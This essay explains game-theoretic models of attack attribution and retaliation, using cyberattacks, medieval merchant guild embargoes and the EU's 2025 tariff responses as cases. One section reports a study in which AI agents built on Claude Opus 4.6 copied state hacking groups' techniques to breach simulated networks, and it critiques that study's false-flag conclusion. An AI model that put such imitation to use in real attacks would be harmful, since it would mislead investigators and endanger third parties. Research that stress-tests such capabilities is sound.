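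*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses the case to introduce a theory of how an attacker can hide behind a more obvious suspect. It argues that North Korea's record of hacking reduced the retaliation Russia could expect for an attack and helped make Russia more aggressive. The disguise shows that the hackers wanted to avoid blame, but they might have attacked the Games even with nobody to imitate.

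### Three kinds of mistake

Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, can go wrong in three ways. In a false alarm, the target perceives an attack that never happened. In August 2018 the US Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database, but the intruders were hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired to simulate an attack. In a detection failure, the target misses a real attack, as Iran did with Stuxnet.

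The Pyeongchang hackers wanted a misidentification, in which the target blames the wrong attacker. The US Defense Department made one in 1998, when it found intruders in its networks while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. It traced them to Abu Dhabi, at first blamed Iraq, and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

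Detection failures and misidentifications make an attack safer for the attacker. False alarms make attacking safer relative to not attacking, because they increase the risk of retaliation against someone who did nothing.

### From evidence to retaliation

The model of Baliga and colleagues has one target and n potential attackers. With probability γ, one attacker, chosen at random, gets a chance to attack and decides whether to take it. Otherwise nobody gets a chance. The target sees only a signal s, which stands for all its evidence about what happened, such as which systems failed, where the servers were and how the hackers wrote their code. If the signal is that everything looks normal, the target never retaliates.

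| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| xᵢ | what attacker i gains by attacking, if suffering retaliation costs it 1 |
| yᵢ | what the target gains by retaliating against i, if hitting an innocent party costs it 1 |
| pᵢ | the probability that i attacks when it gets the chance |
| πᵢˢ | the probability of signal s if i attacks |
| π₀ˢ | the probability of signal s if nobody attacks |
| rᵢˢ | the probability that the target retaliates against i after signal s |
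| βᵢˢ | the probability, given signal s, that i is guilty |

Each attacker knows its own x and the target knows its own y, but the others know only the odds. An attacker attacks if its gain is above a cutoff:

x*ᵢ = Σₛ (πᵢˢ − π₀ˢ) rᵢˢ.

The cutoff is the chance of retaliation after an attack minus the chance of retaliation after doing nothing. The attack condition assumed that doing nothing is safe. Here the target may retaliate against an innocent agent after a false alarm, so only the risk added by attacking counts.

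Suppose the target retaliates after every alarm. If an alarm follows 80% of attacks and 10% of quiet periods, attacking raises the chance of retaliation by 70 percentage points, so the attacker's gain must exceed 70% of the harm retaliation would cause. If an alarm is 80% likely whether or not there is an attack, attacking doesn't change the chance of retaliation, so any gain is enough, even though the attacker will suffer retaliation most of the time.

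The target, for its part, works out who is probably guilty using Bayes' rule:

βᵢˢ = γpᵢπᵢˢ / [nπ₀ˢ + γ Σⱼ pⱼ(πⱼˢ − π₀ˢ)].

Retaliating against suspect i gives the target a payoff of yᵢ if i is guilty and yᵢ − 1 if i is innocent. The average payoff is yᵢ − (1 − βᵢˢ), so the target retaliates when the benefit yᵢ exceeds 1 − βᵢˢ, the chance that it has the wrong party. To judge that chance, the target needs both forensic evidence and a belief about how often each suspect attacks. Because of that belief, one attacker's behaviour can affect another's safety.

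### Hiding behind a bolder attacker

In this example, there are two attackers and γ is 0.9, so each attacker gets 450 chances to attack in 1,000 periods. An alarm follows 80% of attacks, whoever makes them, and 10% of periods without an attack. The table compares the results when both attackers take 20% of their chances with the results when the first stays at 20% and the second takes 60%.

| Source of the alarm | Second attacks 20% of the time | Second attacks 60% of the time |
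|---|---|---|
| First attacker | 72 | 72 |
| Second attacker | 72 | 216 |
| False alarm | 82 | 64 |
| Chance that the first is guilty | 72/226 = 0.32 | 72/352 = 0.20 |

The first attacker has changed nothing, but an alarm is now much weaker evidence against it. Suppose the target's benefit from retaliating is equally likely to be anything between 0.5 and 0.8. In the first case, the target retaliates against the first attacker when that benefit exceeds 0.68, about 40% of the time. In the second case, the benefit must exceed about 0.80, which happens less than 2% of the time. The first attacker's cutoff falls from 0.28 to 0.01, so almost any gain now makes an attack worthwhile.

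If the first attacker responds by attacking more often, some of the suspicion shifts away from the second, which can then attack more as well. The calculation has to continue until neither wants to change how often it attacks. If each attacker's gain is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, both attack 47% of the time in equilibrium. If every possible gain of the second attacker is then raised by 0.5, the second attacks 80% of the time and the first attacks 57% of the time, even though the first's own gains haven't changed.

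Baliga and colleagues prove that their model has only one equilibrium, so boldness can't feed on itself without limit. In some economic models of crime waves, by contrast, more crime overstretches the police, which invites still more crime, and the same town can settle at a low level or a high one. If Baliga and colleagues' model had a second equilibrium with more attacks, the attacker whose attack rate rose by the largest factor would be at least as suspect as before after every alarm. The target would retaliate against it at least as often, so it would have no reason to attack more.

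Suspicion of an attacker depends mostly on how its rate compares with other attackers' rates. If both attackers in the table double their rates from 20% to 40%, suspicion doesn't shift from one to the other. The chance that the first is guilty after an alarm still rises from 0.32 to 0.41, because a smaller share of alarms are false.

An attacker that estimates retaliation only from its own history with the target will miss how other countries' actions change its risk. The risk can fall when the target suspects a more active rival instead, and it rises again once that rival attacks less.

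### When better attribution backfires

Uncertainty about the culprit may protect attackers. Baliga and colleagues show that whether better attribution deters them depends on which mistakes the target corrects.

| Change in the target's evidence | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|
| It detects more attacks and always traces the new ones correctly | Never weakens it |
| It has fewer false alarms | Never weakens it |
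| It detects more attacks and is as good at tracing them as before | Never weakens it |
| It stops noticing attacks for which it would not have punished the culprit anyway | Never weakens it |
| It detects more attacks, but the new ones are hard to trace | Can weaken it |
| It refines evidence that was already enough for retaliation | Can weaken it |

The fourth row is odd because it implies that a target can be better off not detecting some attacks. Detecting an attack without being able to identify the culprit does nothing for deterrence, and it makes the evidence against everyone else less clear. After the 1998 mistake, the United States might have hesitated to respond to a real Iraqi intrusion. If so, it would have been better off never noticing hacks like the teenagers'.

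The fifth row gives an invented example in which Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. When they have the chance to attack, Israel does so 80% of the time and Saudi Arabia 50%. Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest produce evidence that points to Israel. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, to look Israeli or to look Saudi. Evidence against Israel is right 76% of the time and evidence against Saudi Arabia is always right, so Iran retaliates in either case.

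Then Iran improves its detection and catches every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia is now correct only 38% of the time, so Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation and attacks at every chance. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so evidence pointing to Israel is now correct only 62% of the time, and Iran stops acting on that too. Iran's better detection thus leads both countries to attack whenever they can, and Iran never retaliates.

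In the last row's example, the United States faces only North Korea. An alarm follows three quarters of attacks and a quarter of quiet periods, North Korea gains 1/3 from an attack, and the United States retaliates if it is at least 50% sure. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and find it in a quarter of attacks. An alarm without the code is now weaker evidence, because a real attack might have contained it. At the old attack rate, such an alarm would mean only a 40% chance that North Korea had attacked, so the United States wouldn't retaliate. If it retaliated only when it found the code, the one-in-four chance of punishment wouldn't outweigh a gain of 1/3, so North Korea attacks more often. Its attack rate rises to a third, at which point an alarm without the code again means a 50% chance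 of an attack, enough for the United States to retaliate.

These results assume that attackers know how good the target's evidence is. A secret improvement can only help the target, because it makes retaliation more accurate without giving attackers a reason to change their behaviour. An attacker therefore has to guess how good the evidence is, and it can't tell whether R has gone up or down just from learning that the target has invested in attribution.

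### Who gets imitated

In an extension of the model, one attacker can disguise its attacks as another's. Other things being equal, the attacker prefers to imitate a suspect that is more aggressive, easier to copy, or easier to detect and identify. Evidence against a suspect is more convincing when that suspect's real attacks are usually traced to it. North Korea was at least an aggressive suspect, since the United States had already blamed it for hacking Sony Pictures in 2014.

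Imitation can also protect the party being imitated. In the early 2000s hackers took helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from American military networks in a series of intrusions called Titan Rain. Investigators traced the intrusions to China, but Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) explains that rogue Chinese civilians or another country could have been behind them. Baliga and colleagues suggest that fear of false flags was a key reason for American restraint towards China. China's reputation made it attractive for others to hide behind Chinese computers, which gave China a way to deny its own attacks.

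A real attacker may use a false flag because it wants the target to retaliate against the wrong party. The model leaves out this motive because it assumes that no attacker cares what happens to the others. Baliga told Kellogg Insight that anyone who wanted a war between the United States and China would have every reason to stage a hack that looked Chinese.

The prediction about whom an attacker will imitate also depends on the assumption that only one attacker can use disguises. If several could, they might all imitate the same scapegoat simply because the others did, and the model would have more than one equilibrium.

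### Deciding on retaliation in advance

So far the target has decided whether to retaliate after seeing the evidence. By then retaliation can't prevent the attack, so the target compares only the benefit of hitting the right party with the harm of hitting the wrong one. A target that can commit to a policy beforehand, for instance by announcing a doctrine and penalising commanders who depart from it, also considers the attacks the policy will prevent. Baliga and colleagues prove that under the best such policy no attacker attacks more often than when the target decides afterwards, and usually all of them attack less.

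A target can do better than retaliating more after every signal. In one of the paper's examples, a single attacker has a chance to attack half the time and would gain either 0.25 or 1, with equal odds. A strong signal follows half of attacks and a sixth of quiet periods. A weak signal appears a third of the time whether or not there was an attack. If the target can't commit to a policy in advance, it retaliates half the time after either signal. Attacking then adds only 1/6 to the probability of retaliation, so the attacker takes every chance.

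If the target commits to a policy in advance, it ignores the weak signal and retaliates three quarters of the time after the strong one. Attacking then raises the attacker's risk of retaliation by 0.25, just enough to deter it when its gain is low, so it attacks at only half of its opportunities. The target sometimes has to retaliate when it would rather not, but it no longer punishes anyone after the weak signal, where punishment did not deter attacks.

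This is an argument against Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's proposal to hold governments responsible for any cyber attack launched from their territory, because location alone is weak evidence of who attacked. It is also an argument against concentrating threats on the most aggressive countries, as the Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy did with Russia and China. Threats work best against attackers that are easy to trace or that a small extra risk would deter.

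In the model, giving the target a more destructive weapon never weakens deterrence, but giving it a milder one can. A target unsure who attacked may use the milder weapon where it would otherwise have used the stronger one, and attackers can foresee this. Schelling's objection to oversized threats does not apply here, because the target keeps its old weapon and uses the more destructive one only when that suits it. The result does not account for wider dangers, such as making nuclear replies to non-nuclear attacks seem normal.

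### Knowing the culprit and doing nothing

Baliga and colleagues assume that a target always gains by retaliating against a culprit it is sure of. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption. In its "blame game", an attacker is either vulnerable to blame or not. Blame can mean a public accusation or a counterattack. When the target blames a vulnerable attacker, the attacker loses l and the target gains g. Blaming an invulnerable attacker does it no harm and leaves the target worse off.

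A knowledgeable target can trace the attack and tell whether the attacker is vulnerable. Any other target has to rely on v, its estimate of the probability that the attacker is vulnerable. If blaming an invulnerable attacker costs it C and doing nothing costs it n, for example in public anger, it should blame when vg − (1 − v)C > −n, which rearranges to

v > (C − n) / (g + C).

With C at 10, g at 4 and n at 2, the target needs to be 57% sure that the attacker is vulnerable before it assigns blame. If public anger raises n to 6, 29% is enough. A knowledgeable target always blames a vulnerable attacker, but it blames an invulnerable one only when staying silent would hurt the target more than speaking.

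When Israel bombed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria, the Syrian government did not immediately acknowledge the attack or accuse Israel. Edwards and colleagues consider this rational. Syria probably knew who was responsible but had no good way to respond, and accusing Israel without responding would have made it look weak. They explain Japan's silence about China's halt to rare-earth exports in 2010 in the same way. By contrast, public pressure pushed the United States into blaming Russia for the theft of Democratic Party emails in 2016, although President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work.

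They also have a different explanation for American restraint towards China. The United States considers economic espionage illegitimate, so it may not want to respond with economic espionage of its own, and other responses risk escalation. On this account, the United States knew enough to retaliate but had no suitable means. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the restraint alone which mattered more.

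An attacker therefore shouldn't assume it has escaped detection just because the target is silent. Edwards and colleagues suggest that Iran's initial silence about Stuxnet could have been a rational choice to tolerate the attack. But Iran was also silent because it thought its machines were faulty, and an outside observer couldn't tell the two reasons apart.

In the game, an invulnerable attacker should always attack, no matter how well the target can trace the attack. A vulnerable attacker whose target is unsure of that vulnerability should attack if k, the probability that the target is knowledgeable, is below G/l, where G is the attacker's gain. If G is 2 and l is 8, the threshold is 0.25.

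Edwards and colleagues conclude that a target rarely benefits from improving its own attribution. Better attribution can deter an attack, but only if the attacker is vulnerable and believes the improvement is real. By their threshold, such an attacker stops attacking if its estimate of k rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

### Claims of strength that nobody can check

Governments often say that they can retaliate forcefully against hackers, but proving it might mean exposing the flaws their weapons rely on. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) studies whether such claims can deter attacks when nobody can verify them. In the model, the target knows whether its ability to retaliate is high or low and can claim either. A single attacker hears the claim and decides whether to attack. The target then gets noisy evidence and decides whether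 to retaliate.

Claims can't stay fully honest, because one kind of target would gain by lying, but they can stay partly honest. In the equilibrium that Welburn and colleagues describe, a strong target always claims to be strong and a weak one sometimes does. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), the working paper that preceded the article, gives a numerical example comparing this equilibrium with one in which the attacker ignores claims. The claims reduce the overall chance of an attack from 77% to 72% and the target's average loss from 0.36 to 0.30.

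In a second example, with different payoffs, the claims raise the chance of an attack from 26% to 73%, but the target's average loss falls slightly, from 0.260 to 0.249. After claiming to be strong, this target retaliates every time, whether or not it has evidence of an attack. The attacker expects retaliation even if it holds back, so the threat doesn't deter it, and it attacks 96% of the time. A strong target loses little from these attacks, because it loses 1 when attacked but regains 0.9 by retaliating correctly. It also makes fewer mistaken strikes, each of which would lose it 0.6, because the attacker is nearly always guilty.

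The benefit goes entirely to strong targets, whose average loss falls from 0.26 to 0.12, while the average loss of weak targets rises to 0.31. The overall gain is only 0.011, and it depends on a target that recovers 90% of the damage by hitting back and is willing to strike without evidence, so it is a poor basis for a policy of welcoming attacks. The more useful lesson for an attacker is that a target that claims to be strong can be more likely to retaliate, but this is no reason to hold back if the retaliation would come anyway.

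### AI agents that imitate hacking groups

Investigators often recognise a hacking group by its habits. Public databases list each known group's usual techniques, and attackers can read them too. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could copy those habits. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a skilled and usually state-backed group.) They gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the published profiles of five groups, including North Korea's Lazarus Group and the GRU unit accused of the Olympics hack. The agents faced AI defenders in 20 experiments, half on a simulated company network and half on a better-protected military one.

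The agents broke into the company network in all ten experiments. Depending on which group they were imitating, 55% to 80% of the techniques they used there appeared in that group's official profile. The figure was 60% for the GRU unit and 55% for Lazarus. Balassone and colleagues conclude that anyone with access to a capable model could now stage a false flag.

The experiments don't fully support that conclusion. They measured overlap with published profiles but didn't test whether experienced analysts would blame the wrong country. Some techniques are common to many groups, so part of the overlap may come from ordinary hacking rather than good imitation. The agents also didn't reproduce the custom malware or the efforts to destroy evidence that some of these groups are known for. The main experiments all used the same attacking model and software framework, although a preliminary test with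 another framework gave similar results for two of the five groups.

The agents' similarity to one another may matter more than their skill at imitation. In the early stages of an attack, they all behaved alike, whichever group they were copying. On the military network, internal barriers mostly stopped them from getting further, so they left little evidence to distinguish one group from another. If real attackers come to rely on the same AI tools, their attacks could look alike even when nobody is trying to frame anyone.

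In the example with two attackers, suppose the first attacker's attacks left a distinctive trace 80% of the time, and the same trace appeared 10% of the time otherwise, including after attacks by the second. If the target found the trace, the probability that the first attacker was guilty would be 44%, however often the second attacked. If both attackers left the same traces, that probability would be 32%, and it would fall to 20% if the second began attacking more often. AI tools that made attacks look alike would therefore give attackers more opportunity to avoid blame, because the target would be less able to tell them apart.

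Using AI to analyse the evidence may not make up for this. Balassone and colleagues cite research in which language models gave inconsistent and overconfident answers about who was behind an attack. But governments can also intercept communications and recruit informants, so an attacker that copies another group's methods perfectly can still be identified through its own people.

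## Medieval rulers and foreign merchants: whether many victims can punish one offender

Medieval rulers who robbed foreign merchants could rarely blame somebody else, but they had little to fear from the victim. Their fortifications were strong, and a merchant's home town was usually too far away to attack them. The merchant could only stop coming, which cost the ruler some future taxes. One merchant's taxes were trivial in a busy trading centre, so the ruler had to predict whether other merchants would stay away too. R, the probability of retaliation, therefore depended almost entirely on the last factor in the chain, whether the victim's partners would help.

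Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argued in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* that merchant guilds emerged because they made this joint retaliation possible. A guild was an association of traders, usually from one town, that supervised its members' business at home and abroad. Greif presented the model again in a later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

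### One merchant in a hundred

Suppose x merchants visit a city each year and their trade is worth f(x) in total. The city collects a share τ of that value in taxes and spends a share c on protecting the merchants, so it keeps (τ − c)f(x). The value of trade rises with the number of merchants until it peaks at x*, the efficient level. The city can cheat any merchant by robbing them or by failing to protect them. For simplicity, the city's gain in both cases is modeled as the protection cost it saves.

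As an invented example, let f(x) be 200x − x². Trade then peaks at 10,000, with 100 merchants. The city collects 15% of this in taxes and spends 10% of it on protection, so it keeps 500 a year. The merchants' own costs are 60%, which leaves them a profit of 25%. The city values 1 next year at 0.75 today, so a permanent income of 1 a year starting next year is worth 3 today.

If the city cheats one of the 100 merchants, it saves 10. When only the victim stops coming, the other 99 take over nearly all of the lost business, and trade falls from 10,000 to 9,999. The city loses 0.05 a year, worth 0.15 today, so cheating is clearly profitable.

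The general condition for a city to stay honest when each victim boycotts alone is

γ(τ − c) × x f′(x) ≥ c f(x),

where f′(x) is the trade that one more merchant adds and γ is the value today of 1 a year starting next year. The right side is what the city saves by cheating, and the left side is the future income it loses, both per unit of the fraction cheated. At the efficient level f′(x) is zero, because trade has stopped growing. The left side is then zero too, however high the tax and however patient the city. In the example, individual boycotts can protect only 50 merchants. With that few, losing one costs the city about 15 in future income, as much as it saves by cheating.

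Word of mouth may not be enough to deter a city from cheating merchants. If each victim tells four others and all five leave, the city loses 3.75, less than the 10 it gains by cheating. Nine departures would be enough to deter it, but with 1,000 merchants, each trading a tenth as much, it would take 26. Greif and colleagues assume that each merchant is a negligible part of the trade and that the number who hear is proportional to the number cheated. Under those assumptions, word of mouth never deters cheating at the efficient level of trade.

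A guild that can call everyone away changes the calculation, because the city now risks all its future income from trade.

| After the city cheats one merchant of 100 | City saves | City loses, valued today |
|---|---|---|
| Only the victim leaves | 10 | 0.15 |
| The victim and four others leave | 10 | 3.75 |
| The guild finds out 1% of the time and everyone leaves | 10 | 15 on average |
| The guild always finds out and everyone leaves | 10 | 1,500 |

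Cheating all 100 merchants doesn't pay either, because it saves 1,000 and costs 1,500.

The city also benefits from the guild's power to punish it. Without a guild, merchants beyond the first 50 stay away because they know they would be cheated, and the city earns 375 a year instead of 500. Schelling similarly argued that a country can gain by being unable to destroy its enemy's weapons. The city's benefit may explain why some powerful rulers let foreign merchants organise.

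Merchants sometimes punished a ruler without the help of a guild. Around 1050 the ruler of Sicily charged a group of Jewish traders, the Maghribis, a 10% tariff instead of the usual 5%. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and within a year the ruler removed the extra charge. But the tariff affected the whole group, so nobody had to make a sacrifice for someone else. The traders also had another port to use, whereas in the model merchants can't simply move to a rival city.

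### The temptation to break an embargo

An embargo makes trading with the embargoed city more profitable for the merchants who continue. In the example, a merchant earns 25 a year when sharing the market with 99 others, 37.5 when sharing it with 49 others, and would earn almost 50 trading alone. The city can also offer a discount on its tax. When only ten merchants remain, each is so valuable that the city would treat them honestly even at a tax of 13.5%.

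In theory, an embargo could hold anyway. If merchants expect the city to cheat anyone who comes, they stay away, and a city that expects no future trade has no reason to treat the occasional visitor well. Greif and colleagues find this implausible, because a city desperate for trade would welcome the few merchants who came.

If the city does welcome merchants who break the embargo, the embargo is a weaker threat. Up to 50 merchants can trade safely while it lasts, because each can threaten to leave if cheated. The city then loses only 125 a year, which has a present value of 375. Cheating all 100 merchants becomes profitable, and so does cheating a single merchant if the guild has only a 1% chance of finding out.

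Guilds therefore punished their own members. Many had a monopoly on some trade in their home town and could expel anyone who disobeyed. In the example, a privilege worth 60 a year at home would keep a merchant loyal, because he would earn just under 60 by breaking the embargo, even if he traded alone and paid a tax that only covered the cost of protection. Under Flemish rules of 1240, merchants who defied the guild could no longer sell, lodge or eat with the rest, and anyone who ignored this ban had to pay a fine. During a Genoese embargo of Tabriz, in Persia, a merchant fell ill and took the shortest way home, through the city. His father had to justify the journey to Genoa's board of overseas trade, which acquitted the merchant because he had carried no goods.

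In 1284, after an attack on a German ship, German towns stopped sending food to Norway. They enforced the embargo by a cruder method, posting ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. A chronicler reported a famine so severe that the Norwegians had to make amends.

Von der Fehr and Harbord (2018), in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, argue that guilds didn't need to punish members who broke an embargo. Guilds usually demanded compensation before they would resume trade, which gave a city a way to end the embargo. A city that plans to pay and get all the merchants back has no reason to treat the embargo breakers well in the meantime.

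Suppose the city has cheated all 100 merchants, and the guild will return next year for a payment with a present value of 1,000. Until then, 50 merchants offer to break the guild's embargo and trade. If the city deals honestly with them permanently, it earns 375 a year starting now, worth 1,500 today. If it takes their taxes and leaves them unprotected, it gets 1,125 at once, pays the guild 1,000 and gains 1,500 from the trade that resumes, for a total of 1,625. The city would therefore cheat the 50 merchants, who foresee this and stay at home.

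This works only if the guild's demand is moderate. If the guild asked for a payment worth 1,150 today, the city would do better to keep the embargo breakers and treat them well.

### The embargoes of Bruges

Bruges, in Flanders, was one of the great markets of northern Europe. German merchants there belonged to a Kontor, a trading office with its own elected leaders, and their home towns gradually formed a league called the Hansa. When Bruges mistreated the merchants, they could move the Kontor to another town or stop trading with Flanders altogether.

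| Years | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1280–82 | Most foreign merchants in Bruges | Bruges made concessions, then broke its agreement with the Germans |
| 1307–09 | Germans only | Bruges renewed their privileges and respected them for decades |
| 1358–60 | The Hansa towns | Bruges settled and paid damages |
| 1377–78 | The Kontor ordered its merchants to leave | Bruges arrested them and seized their goods, and the Kontor backed down |
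| 1388–92 | The Hansa without the Prussian towns | The Hansa dropped many demands but received 11,100 Flemish pounds |
| 1451 | The Hansa without Cologne and the Prussian towns | The Hansa narrowed the embargo |

Greif explains the first failure by arguing that Bruges had learned which merchants could act together. After 1282 it respected the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but not the Germans, whose Kontor had no authority over Germans outside Bruges. During an embargo, new German merchants could arrive from home and take the business. That began to change in 1284, when Bremen refused to join the embargo of Norway and the other towns responded by shutting its merchants out of every Kontor.

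By 1358 the Hansa was threatening to permanently expel any town or merchant that disobeyed. Bruges offered trading privileges to Cologne, a Hansa member, which refused them, and to Kampen, a non-member, which accepted. Museumsfernsehen's *Proclamation of the Trade Boycott of Flanders* attributes the towns' victory to their unity and adds that grain had become scarce in Bruges.

The 1377–78 attempt failed for a different reason. Bruges learned of the order to leave while the merchants and their goods were still within reach. The merchants could retaliate only after they got out, so the leak let the city strike first.

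Von der Fehr and Harbord doubt that the threat of expulsion kept towns in the embargoes. Bremen's merchants did well outside the Hansa and did not apply to rejoin for 74 years. No other town lost its membership for refusing to join an embargo, and in 1388 the Hansa deliberately spared the Prussian towns from expulsion. Towns took part when it suited them. When the Hansa closed its London office and declared an embargo of England in 1435, Cologne ignored it, and the head of the Teutonic Knights, who ruled Prussia, let six large English ships in to trade.

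Bremen is good evidence that expulsion could fail, but the rarity of expulsions is weaker evidence, because a threat that works seldom has to be carried out. Zoomer (2024), in *‘To his utter undoing in this world’*, notes that the Hansa had no ruler over its towns, yet its offices could threaten merchants with fines and expulsion for taking internal disputes to foreign courts. Surviving records show few merchants going to those courts, and Zoomer suggests that they did not want to risk their trading privileges. However, keeping a dispute inside the Hansa was a smaller sacrifice than giving up a year's trade.

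The record also fits poorly with the compensation theory. If embargo breakers had expected Bruges to cheat them, Kampen would not have accepted Bruges's offer and the Prussian towns would not have kept trading there after 1388. Compensation itself was common, though. In 1438, for example, Bruges paid German merchants 8,000 pounds over the murder of Germans at the nearby port of Sluis.

Payment and a promise did not always make a city safe for foreign merchants. Tabriz's ruler seized Genoese goods in 1340, and Genoa declared an embargo. Four years later the ruler offered full compensation and better treatment, so the merchants went back. They were robbed again, and many died. When a later ruler invited the Italians to return, they refused to rely on a promise.

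Six embargoes of one city can't settle which theory is right. They do suggest that the size of the German trade was a worse guide to R for Bruges than whether the towns had acted together the last time and whether any of them now wanted something else.

### Sharing the spoils

Citizens have the same difficulty punishing their own ruler. Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) models the defence of rights as a coordination problem. A ruler can wrong one of two groups of citizens and stays in power unless both groups resist.

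Suppose, for illustration, that the sovereign takes 4 from A, and resisting costs a group 1. If this happens only once, B gains nothing by helping, so A would have to resist alone and gives in. But B may be the next victim. Suppose a successful robbery leads to another every year, each group is equally likely to be robbed, and a future income of 1 a year is again worth 3 today. Each group then expects to lose 2 a year, which is worth 6 today. Losing power would cost the sovereign 20. The payoffs below are for the sovereign, A and B, in that order.

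| | B gives in | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A gives in | 16, −10, −6 | 16, −10, −7 |
| A resists | 16, −11, −6 | −20, −1, −1 |

If each group expects the other to resist, both resist, because A would lose another 9 by giving in and B another 5. If each expects the other to give in, both give in, because a group that resists alone loses 1 without stopping the sovereign. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the sovereign can't predict from the payoffs alone which will happen. By the attack condition, the sovereign expects to gain from robbing A if the chance of joint resistance is below 16/36, or about 0.44.

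The sovereign can lower that chance by dividing the groups. Suppose it promises to rob only A and to give B a quarter of the proceeds. B gains 1 a year, worth 4 in total, while helping A resist would cost B 1. B therefore gives in regardless of what A does, and the sovereign still keeps 12 of the 16.

B may doubt the promise, since the sovereign could turn on it later. If A is ready to resist, B accepts the bargain when it thinks the sovereign is more than 44% likely to keep its word. If the sovereign promised only to leave B alone, without a share of the spoils, B would have to think this at least 83% likely. A small bribe can therefore win B's agreement even when B doesn't much trust the ruler.

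Bruges was trying something similar when it offered privileges to Cologne. But Cologne's merchants had an organisation that could punish them for accepting, while citizens in the model have to guess what the other group will do. Clear rules can make that guess easier. The agreement that ended the embargo in 1360 listed the merchants' privileges in great detail, which would have made it harder for Bruges to wrong some of them and persuade the rest that nothing had happened.

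### Whether merchants needed guilds to be safe

The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie (2014) argues in *The Economics of Guilds* that guilds existed mainly to enrich their members. She argues that they bought monopolies from rulers and shared the profits with those rulers, at the expense of customers and outsiders. Merchants' security came mostly from public authorities. The counts of Champagne, in France, protected everyone who came to their fairs, using highway police, diplomatic penalties and military force. Venice, Bruges and Amsterdam also flourished under general guarantees, and merchants outside the guilds easily got protection.

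Guilds could make trade more dangerous for everyone else. In 1162 about 1,000 Pisan merchants in Constantinople attacked the 300 members of the Genoese guild, starting a two-day battle. Guilds also took collective reprisals, in which they could seize the goods of all a debtor's fellow members over one unpaid debt. Merchants disliked this practice so much that in 1191 Scandinavian and German traders demanded that Russian rulers outlaw it.

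The model itself gives some support to this view. Greif and colleagues ask how much trade a guild could protect, but its members might not want that much. In the example, each merchant earns 37.5 when 50 trade and 25 when 100 do. Von der Fehr and Harbord point out that a guild maximising its members' individual profits would limit how many traded. It could not keep the number below 50, because the city could safely trade with outsiders up to that number. But 50 merchants would have traded there even without a guild.

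Greif replies that a pure cartel theory can't explain why rulers who had nothing to fear from foreign merchants helped them organise, or why trade often grew afterwards. Genoa's trade with North Africa never exceeded 500 lire a year before a security agreement in 1161. It then rose to more than 1,000, even though the agreement cut customs duties only slightly. A home monopoly could also keep members loyal during an embargo. Greif accepts that the Hansa later used its power to crush competitors.

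That concession applies to some of Ogilvie's best evidence. The fairs of Skåne, then under Danish influence, shrank after the Hansa gained exclusive rights there in 1370, and trade at Bergen in Norway grew when the crown began reducing the Hansa's privileges after 1440. Both cases come after the period in which Greif thinks guilds did most for security. The growth in Genoa's trade is weaker evidence for Greif than it looks, because it followed a treaty between two governments that were political allies.

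The Champagne fairs are harder for Greif to explain. In 1148 Champagne's ruler said that attacks on visiting merchants tended to "nothing less than the ruin of my fairs". The ruler evidently expected an attack on a few merchants to keep many others away, even though the protection covered everyone and did not depend on a guild. Merchants who hear of a robbery may avoid the place to protect their own goods, without meaning to punish anyone. Greif and colleagues allow for news that reaches a few people, but a robbery on the road to a famous fair could frighten far more. A ruler who considered only whether the merchants could organise an embargo would have underestimated the trade at risk.

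## The European Union and the United States tariffs of 2025: retaliation that has to be voted

The United States tariffs of 2025 are relevant here because one government imposed costs on many others, which could respond jointly or not at all. Governments and economists disagree about whether the tariffs were justified, and calling the United States the attacker takes no side in that dispute.

The 27 members of the European Union were better organised than the merchants of medieval Bruges. They share one trade policy, so no member can put its own tariffs on American goods, and written rules set how many members must agree before the EU retaliates. An attacker could read those rules in advance, but it still had to predict how the governments would vote and whether the EU would carry out any retaliation they approved.

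### Two votes for retaliation

In March 2025 the United States put 25% tariffs on steel and aluminium. The European Commission, the EU's executive, announced countermeasures on up to €26 billion of American goods. Cleary Trade Watch's *The EU's Latest Response to Trump II Tariffs* (2025) describes these as matching the scope of the American duties. On 9 April the member states approved a package of about €21 billion, to start in stages from 15 April. Economy Middle East's *EU pauses countermeasures against US tariffs* reports that only Hungary voted against it.

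After the vote, the Commission said it could suspend the measures, but only once the United States agreed to a "fair and balanced" settlement (OPB, 2025). Within hours, President Trump paused most of a separate set of tariffs for 90 days. The next day, the EU suspended its countermeasures for 90 days without such a settlement, although Agence Europe's *In its turn, EU suspends tariffs on US products* notes that the steel and aluminium tariffs they were meant to answer stayed in force. On 14 April, the Commission adopted one legal act imposing the countermeasures and another suspending them, according to Law Society of Ireland's *EU pause on tariffs response now in effect* (2025).

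In July Trump threatened a 30% tariff on EU goods from 1 August. On 24 July the member states approved a larger package covering €93 billion of American goods, due to start on 7 August if talks failed. Again only Hungary voted against (Corlin, 2025, *EU adopts retaliatory hit list in response to US tariffs*). Three days later the two sides reached a deal that set American tariffs at 15% on most EU exports and removed EU tariffs on American industrial goods. The EU suspended the package for six months before any of it took effect.

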